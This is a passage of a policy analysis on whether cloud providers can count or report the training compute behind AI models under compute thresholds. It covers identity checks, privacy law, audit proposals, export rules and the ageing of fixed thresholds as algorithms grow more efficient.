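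In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, a Carnegie Endowment article, Tan (2026) replies in effect that providers choose not to monitor customers' workloads. Providers generally say they don't, but according to Tan they have the technical capability. Tan's claim is too strong for customers who rent bare machines or use confidential computing. A better reply is that the two things SIIA says providers can see are enough to report chip-hours by chip type.

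BSA proposed that foreign customers report to the government themselves once they use a set amount of compute, such as 10^26 operations. The provider would only check that they had reported. This is less work for the provider than the bureau's plan, but it would still have to know which customers are foreign and which have used enough compute to have to report. If it waited for proof that a customer had passed 10^26 operations, it might never ask whether the customer had reported. It would have to use a ceiling or a limit on chip-hours to decide whom to ask, and accept that some of those customers could show they were below the threshold.

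The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted to let providers rely on a customer's statement about its model. As a precedent, it cited a US rule that lets video distributors rely on certificates from programme makers unless they know, or should know, that a certificate is false. Supporters of oversight could accept this if providers were held to the exception. For example, a provider should contact a customer that rents 20,000 H100s for three months but certifies that it is running a small website.

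### Privacy law

The Stored Communications Act is a more serious obstacle because this US law restricts what cloud providers may tell the government about their customers. Unless an exception applies, the government needs a subpoena to get basic facts such as a customer's name and payment details, a court order for other records, and a warrant for the content of communications. BSA and SIIA argued that the proposed reports would have required providers to disclose protected information without a subpoena, court order or warrant. SIIA added that, under a separate law on recording communications data, continuously logging customers' IP addresses without a court order could be illegal.

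Even a report with less technical detail could conflict with the law. BSA's list of protected basic information includes the length and type of service, which could cover a report that a named customer used 42 million H100-hours.

The law does allow disclosure with the customer's consent, and a provider could require consent for very large leases. But BSA doubted that any of the exceptions covered the proposed reports, and a court might ask how voluntary such consent was. BSA's plan for customers to file the reports themselves avoids this question, because the restriction applies to the provider. Congress could also amend the statute to add an exception. As SIIA noted, an executive order or agency rule can't override a statute.

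According to BSA's summary, providers may share records other than content with anyone except a government entity. So an independent private auditor might be able to examine the billing records and tell the government only whether the provider's count was correct. This might not survive a legal challenge if the auditor was working on the government's behalf.

### Breadth, cost and evasion

SIIA objected strongly to the words "could result", because almost any purchase of computing could eventually help train a large model. The proposal also defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, so it might have included small amounts of fine-tuning. SIIA wanted the rule to cover only transactions that actually result in training a large model.

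A provider often can't know that until training is over, if at all. Supporters of oversight would instead limit the duty to large amounts of compute. Tan suggests an audit once a customer exceeds a compute threshold, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest a minimum number of chip-hours per quarter. BSA also preferred a threshold of 10^26 operations to vague "technical parameters", but admitted that a compute threshold would catch harmless uses too, because providers can't tell what a large amount of computing is for.

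SIIA estimated that identity checks could cost the industry $2.5 billion a year by applying the share of revenue that American banks spent on such checks in 2019, about 5.2%, to cloud revenue of $48.6 billion. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited a survey in which a single bank review cost $500–4,500 and took 31–210 days, while the bureau had assumed $39 and 20 minutes.

These figures are a good argument against checking everyone who rents a small server, but $4,500 is only about 0.006% of the bill for a customer about to spend $76 million on one run. The delay is a bigger problem because a 210-day review would take longer than the hypothetical run. BSA wanted providers to give customers access while the checks continued. But the hypothetical cluster passes 10^25 operations on day 15, so checks on customers of this size would have to be finished before the lease starts.

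SIIA also expected malicious customers to evade the checks with false identities or front companies. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition quoted a presidential advisory committee that thought identity checks were unlikely to reduce hackers' abuse of American infrastructure. That finding applies less to AI training, because a hacker can use a cheap server and abandon it after a week, whereas an order for thousands of chips usually goes through a sales team. Front companies could still evade the checks, however. Avellar and Grunewald rate thorough identity checks as only moderately effective, but argue that they can still be useful if they make evasion more expensive.

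### Should identity checks come first?

Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), supported the identity checks but advised the bureau to postpone the AI reports until allied countries adopted similar rules. They warned that if only American providers had to report, both honest and malicious developers would have a reason to rent elsewhere. They also wanted the bureau to explain more clearly what danger the AI reports were meant to address, and to set an adjustable compute threshold.

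Supporters of faster action can reply that the United States has influence over foreign data centres too, because many use American chips. Tan notes that the bureau can include conditions on cloud access in the export licences for those chips. *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026), published by both Issues in Science and Technology and CNAS, argues that what providers know informally about their big customers can't replace structured verification and reporting.

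CSET's order still makes practical sense, because a regulator can't combine records from several accounts without knowing who owns them. But the government couldn't tell from identity checks alone which customers have enough chips to matter. Providers could also report each customer's chip count at little extra cost.

### Five possible duties

For the imaginary run of 20,000 H100s over 88 days, a regulator could ask the provider for any of the following:

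| Duty | Does the provider have the facts? | What the regulator would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Check the identity of large customers | Yes, after an investigation | The developer's name and owners, before day 1 |
| Report chip-hours by chip type | Yes | 480,000 H100-hours a day, 42 million in total |
| Report the maximum rate of use | Yes | 2.0 × 10^19 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, or 4.0 × 10^19 with 8-bit numbers |
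| Check the customer's declaration against records | Partly | A declared total of 6 × 10^25, which fits the bill at 40% utilization |
| Report total operations per model | No | Any figure up to 3.0 × 10^26 |

Providers can meet the first three duties without guessing utilization. A regulator also learns the size of the lease at the start, early enough to contact the developer.

Reports of chip-hours need to include the chip type. At 16-bit peak speed, reaching 10^26 operations takes 28 million chip-hours on H100s but 12 million on the GB300s that Reflection AI used for Beam. A limit set in chip-hours alone would therefore allow more computation with each new generation of chips, unless the regulator kept lowering it.

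If the regulator wanted a report on every H100 customer that could have reached 10^26 operations, it would set the limit at 14 million chip-hours, which assumes full 8-bit speed. The imaginary developer passes that limit on day 30. The provider would then have to report the developer, but would not have to claim that it had crossed California's threshold. The provider could just state that the customer has used 14 million H100-hours, which is true whatever the developer did with the chips.

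The fourth duty combines what the customer knows with what the provider can check, but the provider would catch only crude lies. Suppose the developer declares 9 × 10^24 operations to stay below the European Union's threshold. Spread over 42 million H100-hours, that is 6% of the chips' peak 16-bit throughput, low enough for the provider to question the figure. The developer could answer that it spent most of the lease serving users, and the provider would need other evidence to disprove that.

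A smaller lie would raise no suspicion. If the developer trained with 8-bit numbers at 40% of peak, the true total would be 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is over California's threshold. If it declared half of that, the provider would calculate 40% of 16-bit peak, which is an ordinary figure.

The fifth duty would require the provider to certify a number it can't determine. Facing heavy penalties, the provider would probably report the ceiling or copy the customer's figure. If it copied the figure, the regulator would have two reports that seem to confirm each other but come from the same source.

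### Auditing the compute supplied

Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, published in September 2026, asks providers for more than chip-hours. In their "compute provisioning audit", the provider collects its allocation logs and billing records for each customer, and any utilization or power readings it has. It then applies the hardware formula to each of the customer's jobs, adds up the results and checks that the hours match those it billed. Twice a year, it sends the totals and supporting records to the Bureau of Industry and Security or to an accredited auditor. Like Seferis and Fist, Avellar and Grunewald think providers would probably also need to share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

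Utilization and number format are again the two gaps. A provider that can't measure utilization can estimate it from power consumption or use a default. Avellar and Grunewald don't say what the default should be, or which number format should determine the peak speed. For the imaginary run, a default of 30% of 16-bit peak gives 4.5 × 10^25 operations, and 50% of 8-bit peak gives 1.5 × 10^26.

A default utilization rate could also distort what customers let providers measure. If the default were 30%, a customer running at 50% would have a reason to turn on confidential mode so that the provider had to count it at 30%, while a customer running at 15% would prefer to be measured. Reported totals would then tend to be too low, mostly because of the most efficient users.

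These problems matter less for Avellar and Grunewald's purpose, which is to verify a possible future cap on how much compute a foreign cloud provider may supply to certain customers. Such a cap applies to a customer, so nobody has to work out which operations went into which model. If the government defined the cap in chip-hours or at peak speed, utilization wouldn't matter either.

The audits would be less useful for a threshold on training compute. If the imaginary run started on 1 January, it would end in late March, but a report covering January to June would arrive in July at the earliest. If it started in mid-May, its operations would be split evenly between two reports. Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits as novel, moderately effective and relatively invasive, and would limit them to large customers in high-risk places.

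### Leaving the count to the developer

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed that developers log all their chip-hours by purpose. This would shift the counting from cloud providers to developers, who know what each job was for.

Consider the larger version of the imaginary project, which includes later training, private synthetic text and an abandoned run. If all of this work ran on H100s at 40% of 16-bit peak, a log could look like this:

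| Purpose | Chip-hours | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining run | 42 million | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 21 million | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| Writing private synthetic text | 14 million | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Abandoned run | 11 million | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| **Total** | **88 million** | **12.5 × 10^25** |

The provider sees only the 88 million chip-hours. Even if it correctly guessed that utilization was 40%, it would calculate 1.25 × 10^26 operations, which is the wrong total under both the EU's guidelines and California's law. With the log, a regulator can leave out the abandoned run and decide separately whether the synthetic text counts. The developer can also supply the utilization for each row from its training software.

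A regulator could check such a log against the bills from each provider the developer used, because the hours in the log have to add up to the hours billed. Leaving out a whole rented cluster would therefore be risky. A developer could still label training as "serving users" without changing the total, and an inspector would need technical evidence from the cluster or access to the developer's files to catch that. The regulator can't check the hours this way for chips that the developer owns, because no provider bills for them.

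A log of this kind would fill an obvious gap in California, where developers don't currently have to give the state any compute figure.

### Remote access and export law

American law on cloud access has meanwhile moved towards the question of whether Chinese companies should be able to rent chips they aren't allowed to buy. Tan describes how INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, used about 2,300 NVIDIA Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent, a much larger Chinese company, made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for 15,000 Blackwell chips. Such arrangements were legal when Tan wrote in May 2026, even for chips inside the United States.

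The Remote Access Security Act would treat remote use of controlled chips as an export. If the Bureau of Industry and Security issued rules under the act, providers would have to verify that their customers and end users were unrestricted or licensed. An earlier version of the bill passed the House of Representatives but stalled in the Senate. The House has since passed a revised version, which was still before Congress in July 2026, according to Avellar and Grunewald.

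Supporters argue that it makes little sense to ban a company from buying a chip while letting it use the same chip over the internet. Opponents fear that China will retaliate and that the cost of checking customers will push foreign data centres towards Chinese chips. Tan adds that American intelligence agencies can legally collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad, so Chinese customers on American clouds may be a useful source of intelligence.

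Tan also reports an argument that individual customers are too small to matter, because 2,300 Blackwell chips are "orders of magnitude fewer" than it takes to train a new frontier model. But the thresholds in AI law are lower than the compute needed for such a model. If INF Tech's 2,300 chips are as fast as the GB300s used to train Beam and run at 40% utilization, they could reach 10^25 operations in eight weeks. Under the same assumptions, Tencent's 15,000 chips could reach 10^26 in under three months. At the 13% utilization of Beam's training, each would take about three times as long.

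Tan recommends starting with strict identity checks for companies on the US Entity List (which restricts exports to named foreign organizations) and their affiliates. Exceeding a compute threshold would trigger an audit. The article in Issues in Science and Technology goes further by proposing government oversight of cloud operations that matter for national security. Under either approach, a provider can identify a large customer without first calculating a model's training compute.

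The bureau acted before Congress, with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's summary, the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. It also requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned customers.

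According to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule aims to stop companies from getting around chip controls through data centres in third countries. The rule gives those data centres a strong reason to find out who ultimately owns a customer and how much compute it is getting. The Remote Access Security Act would extend controls to rentals inside the United States as well. Tan explains that the bureau has had few tools there because a sale to a company operating in the country isn't normally an export.

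## Does total compute still pick out the models that matter?

Even if a cloud provider could count every operation that went into a customer's model, a regulator couldn't tell from the count how capable the model is, because capability also depends on algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from each operation. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which puts them below California's threshold. Some of those models had advanced the frontier of AI.

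### Getting more from each operation

According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, algorithms can improve through more efficient use of data and parameters, better training procedures and new model designs, such as mixture-of-experts models like Beam, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Developers can also improve the data, for instance by removing duplicates and badly written pages, so that a model learns more from the same number of tokens. They have a growing reason to do so because, by an estimate the paper cites, language models will have used up the public stock of human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032.

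Distillation lets a small model benefit from the training of a large one. Suppose the imaginary 500-billion-parameter model writes 1 trillion tokens of private text, and its developer trains a 50-billion-parameter model on that text and 9 trillion other tokens. Training the small model takes 3 × 10^24 operations and writing the text takes 10^24. The total, 4 × 10^24, is below the European Union's threshold of 10^25. The 6 × 10^25 operations that went into the large model don't count, although the small model would probably be weaker without them.

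California and the EU count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but an operation of reinforcement learning doesn't add the same capability as an operation of pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), explains that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Pretraining loss is a model's error in predicting text before this stage begins. It doesn't reflect what the model learns afterward, so two models with the same loss can differ a great deal in what they can do.

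Longer reasoning when a model is in use does not add to its training compute. Each token the imaginary model writes takes about 10^12 operations, so a 500-token answer takes about 5 × 10^14. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about a hundred times as many operations and may solve a problem it would otherwise get wrong.

A provider couldn't detect most of these improvements even with perfect instruments. If two customers each train a 500-billion-parameter model of the same design on 20 trillion tokens, but one has chosen its text much more carefully, the chips still do the same multiplications in the same order, so power, network traffic, utilization and training time are the same. A new model design might change the traffic pattern, but the provider couldn't tell from the pattern whether the design was better.

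### How a fixed threshold ages

According to research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, better algorithms halve every nine months the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance, for both image classifiers and language models.

President Biden's order set its threshold at 10^26 operations in October 2023. If a model needed exactly that many at the time, here is how many an equally capable model would need in December 2026, 38 months later:

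| Efficiency doubles every | Operations needed in December 2026 | Time until a tenth of the operations is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1 year 8 months |
| 9 months | 5.4 × 10^24 | 2 years 6 months |
| 12 months | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3 years 4 months |
| 18 months | 2.3 × 10^25 | 5 years |

At the nine-month rate, a model just over the American threshold in 2023 could have an equally capable successor below the EU's lower threshold.

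The other rows are there because the nine-month figure is uncertain. It comes from research done before 2025, so it doesn't account for the large reinforcement learning runs since then, and an average over many methods is a poor guide to any one developer. More recent numbers are mostly guesswork. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, guesses that methods new in 2026 are worth about three times as much compute. At one doubling every nine months, a threefold gain would take about 14 months.

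"Effective compute" is an attempt to put both kinds of progress into one number:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency relative to a reference method

If the imaginary developer's methods are three times as efficient as the reference, its 6 × 10^25 operations amount to 1.8 × 10^26 operations of effective compute. Heim and Koessler report that the training compute of leading models had been growing about fourfold a year. Algorithms that double in efficiency every nine months multiply that growth by 2.5, so effective compute would have grown about tenfold a year.

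### How much compute do frontier models use?

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, some with considerably fewer, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). McCandlish said outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. Much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms, and McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much bigger.

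According to a LessWrong post about the disclosure, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the total includes reinforcement learning. That makes the total roughly comparable with California's threshold.

Nesov, replying to that post, was one of those who had guessed too high. Nesov's earlier guess for the Claude Opus 4 models was 3 × 10^26 operations with 8-bit numbers, or about 50,000 H100s' worth of computing. The new guess is 25,000 H100s' worth with 16-bit numbers, about a quarter as many operations. To fit Anthropic's profit margins, Nesov also had to assume lower utilization when the chips serve users, perhaps 40% instead of 60–70%. Cloud providers don't know the number format or utilization either, and those two unknowns threw off a careful outsider's estimate by a factor of four.

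McCandlish sees the disclosure as a reason to lower the threshold. McCandlish says that Anthropic considered 10^26 a starting point when it endorsed California's SB 53 (Anthropic, 2025), but that it has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. McCandlish also says that an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, fell outside the rules because they relied on the higher threshold alone.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks a threshold of 10^25 operations is far too low. He began objecting in October, the day after Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the start of a post in which he allows that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but warns that the bill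 will "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he added at the end of November that leading models take roughly 10^27 operations to train, about a hundred times the threshold, and that big laboratories can absorb the cost of safety rules more easily than small ones.

Sacks's figure of 10^27 operations is about what the old trend would predict. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations in mid-2024, and fourfold growth every year from there gives about 10^27 by the end of 2026. The figure might be right for the very largest models, because McCandlish spoke only of "most" Claude models, and Nesov thinks the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, probably took more than 10^26. But McCandlish's disclosure casts doubt on Sacks's further assumption that a model far below 10^27 is far behind the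 frontier.

### Would the lower line burden small companies?

Sacks has a good case on compute alone. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $13 million, assuming 40% utilization and $1.80 per H100-hour, and many startups can afford that.

However, the framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would add a financial test to the compute threshold. Its duties would apply to a developer only if it trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A startup would need to pay for almost 80 runs of 10^25 operations in a year to reach the spending limit. Companies above these limits can probably afford the main duties, which include a risk report every six months and a review by an outside evaluator.

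*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, as saying that the draft bill turns the framework's ideas into legislative language. If the draft keeps the revenue and spending tests, it wouldn't cover most of Silicon Valley now, though Sacks did write "eventually". As chips get cheaper and more companies earn money from AI, a bank or a software firm might meet both tests without being near the frontier.

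Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already answered the general complaint in August. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, often by exempting companies with low revenue or spending. McCandlish adds that the lower threshold could affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do. This is plausible, since a less efficient rival needs more operations to train an equally good model, so its model is more likely to be over 10^26 already.

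Safety advocates attacked the same draft as too weak. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) mainly objects that the draft makes dangerous models hard to block and sets no standards for evaluators. Those problems would remain wherever Congress set the compute threshold.

### Is compute still a good first filter?

The researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that training compute is a doubtful guide to risk and that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the thresholds' purpose, which is to serve as a first filter. They agree that a model's measured capabilities, its effective compute or a proper risk estimate would each be a better guide to risk, but say that none of these works early and cheaply enough to be a first filter. Heim and Koessler would also let a developer drop precautions triggered by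 a compute threshold if later tests showed they were unnecessary.

The Claude figures support Hooker's argument that compute thresholds become obsolete. California's threshold took effect in January 2026, and most of that year's releases from one of the leading developers were under it. But the figures don't show that compute can no longer identify the models that matter, since a lower threshold of 10^25 operations might still catch most of those releases.

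But a regulator can't keep lowering the threshold indefinitely. At the nine-month rate, it would have to drop from 10^25 to 10^24 after another two and a half years. About 380 H100s running at 34% utilization can reach 10^24 operations in 90 days, which costs about $1.5 million. Cloud providers would then have to ask a great many ordinary customers what they were doing, and the exemption for universities and small companies would depend entirely on tests of revenue or spending.

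Heim and Koessler also see reasons to raise a threshold over time. Experience may show that models just above it are harmless, or society may become better at withstanding attacks. Cheaper computing and better algorithms can also bring more developers with few resources under the rules, which makes the rules more of a burden. Better algorithms are therefore a reason to lower or raise the threshold, depending on whether a regulator worries more about missing dangerous models or about burdening small companies.

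The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would originally have let a Commerce Department official raise its compute threshold but not lower it. The July version of the bill sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The official would have to review the threshold at least every two years and could raise it after considering "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". If efficiency doubles every nine months, the capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take only 1.6 × 10^25 in two years, and the official could respond only by asking Congress for a new law. The bill's sponsors have since revised it.

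The same problem affects proposals for international agreements that would monitor large computing clusters. backslashN worries that if frontier models need so little compute, unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to train them, and such agreements may come too late. Nesov is less alarmed. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, which is a guess, and new methods are three times as efficient, a model at the same level would still take 10^26 operations. Monitoring would then still work, but the limit would have to be a third as high.

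### What could replace it?

Here are the main candidates, with what a cloud provider could find out about each:

| Trigger | When it becomes known | What a cloud provider could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Estimated before training | An upper limit |
| Effective compute | After the developer compares its methods with a reference | An upper limit on operations, but not the efficiency |
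| Pretraining loss | During pretraining | Nothing, unless it can read the training logs |
| Capability tests | Once there is a model to test | Nothing |
| Developer's spending | From its accounts | Its own bill, which is a lower limit |
| Developer's revenue | From its accounts | Nothing, in general |
| Number of users | After release | At most, the amount of traffic |

**Effective compute** would fix the ageing problem if anyone could measure it reliably. A developer can train small models with an old method and a new one, and see how much more compute the old method needs to reach the same loss. But the gain may differ for large models, or for coding rather than predicting text. The new method is also likely to be among the developer's most valuable secrets. A regulator could avoid asking for it by publishing a threshold that falls in line with average efficiency gains, which providers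 could compare with their own records. But that threshold would miss developers whose methods are much better than average, which are the ones the adjustment is meant to catch.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories agree on common limits based on **pretraining loss** and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But a limit based on loss would leave out everything that reinforcement learning adds, be easy to game, and push laboratories to shift more effort to reinforcement learning.

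**Capability tests** come closest to measuring what legislators care about. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress, including the revised FRONTIER Act, that would set up a regulator to have advanced models evaluated and give the government power to block dangerous ones. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. But tests come too late to help a regulator decide which training runs to watch.

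Forecasts don't solve this, since developers can predict a model's loss much better than its particular abilities. Some researchers think sudden jumps in ability are an illusion created by the many tests that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* replies that such tests are often the right ones, since a maths answer is either correct or not. Either way, the developer has to test the finished model to find out whether it can do something dangerous.

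**Spending and revenue** are much easier to check, but they describe the company, not the model. The exact wording also affects which companies are covered. In the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a "large" developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development costs over three years. A startup that had spent $2 billion of its investors' money but had no revenue would not be "large", but Anthropic's framework would cover it if it spent more than $1 billion of that in one year.

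A customer's bill lets a cloud provider estimate the maximum number of operations the customer ran on the rented chips, but only the minimum it spent. A customer that rents 20,000 H100s for a year pays about $315 million, so the provider knows that the customer spent at least that much. If the provider had billed a customer $1 billion for AI development, it could prove that the customer had passed a $1 billion limit. It could never prove that a customer was below the limit, because the customer also pays salaries and may rent chips elsewhere.

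Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests to catch the most capable models, or with the number of users to catch the most widely used. None of these combinations deals well with a small company that has a very efficient method. Its compute, spending and revenue could all be below the limits, it might have few users, and its cloud provider would see an ordinary customer with a few hundred chips. Anthropic's framework says that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense if dangerous models come to need less compute. The company would then have to test its model even if its cloud use looked ordinary.
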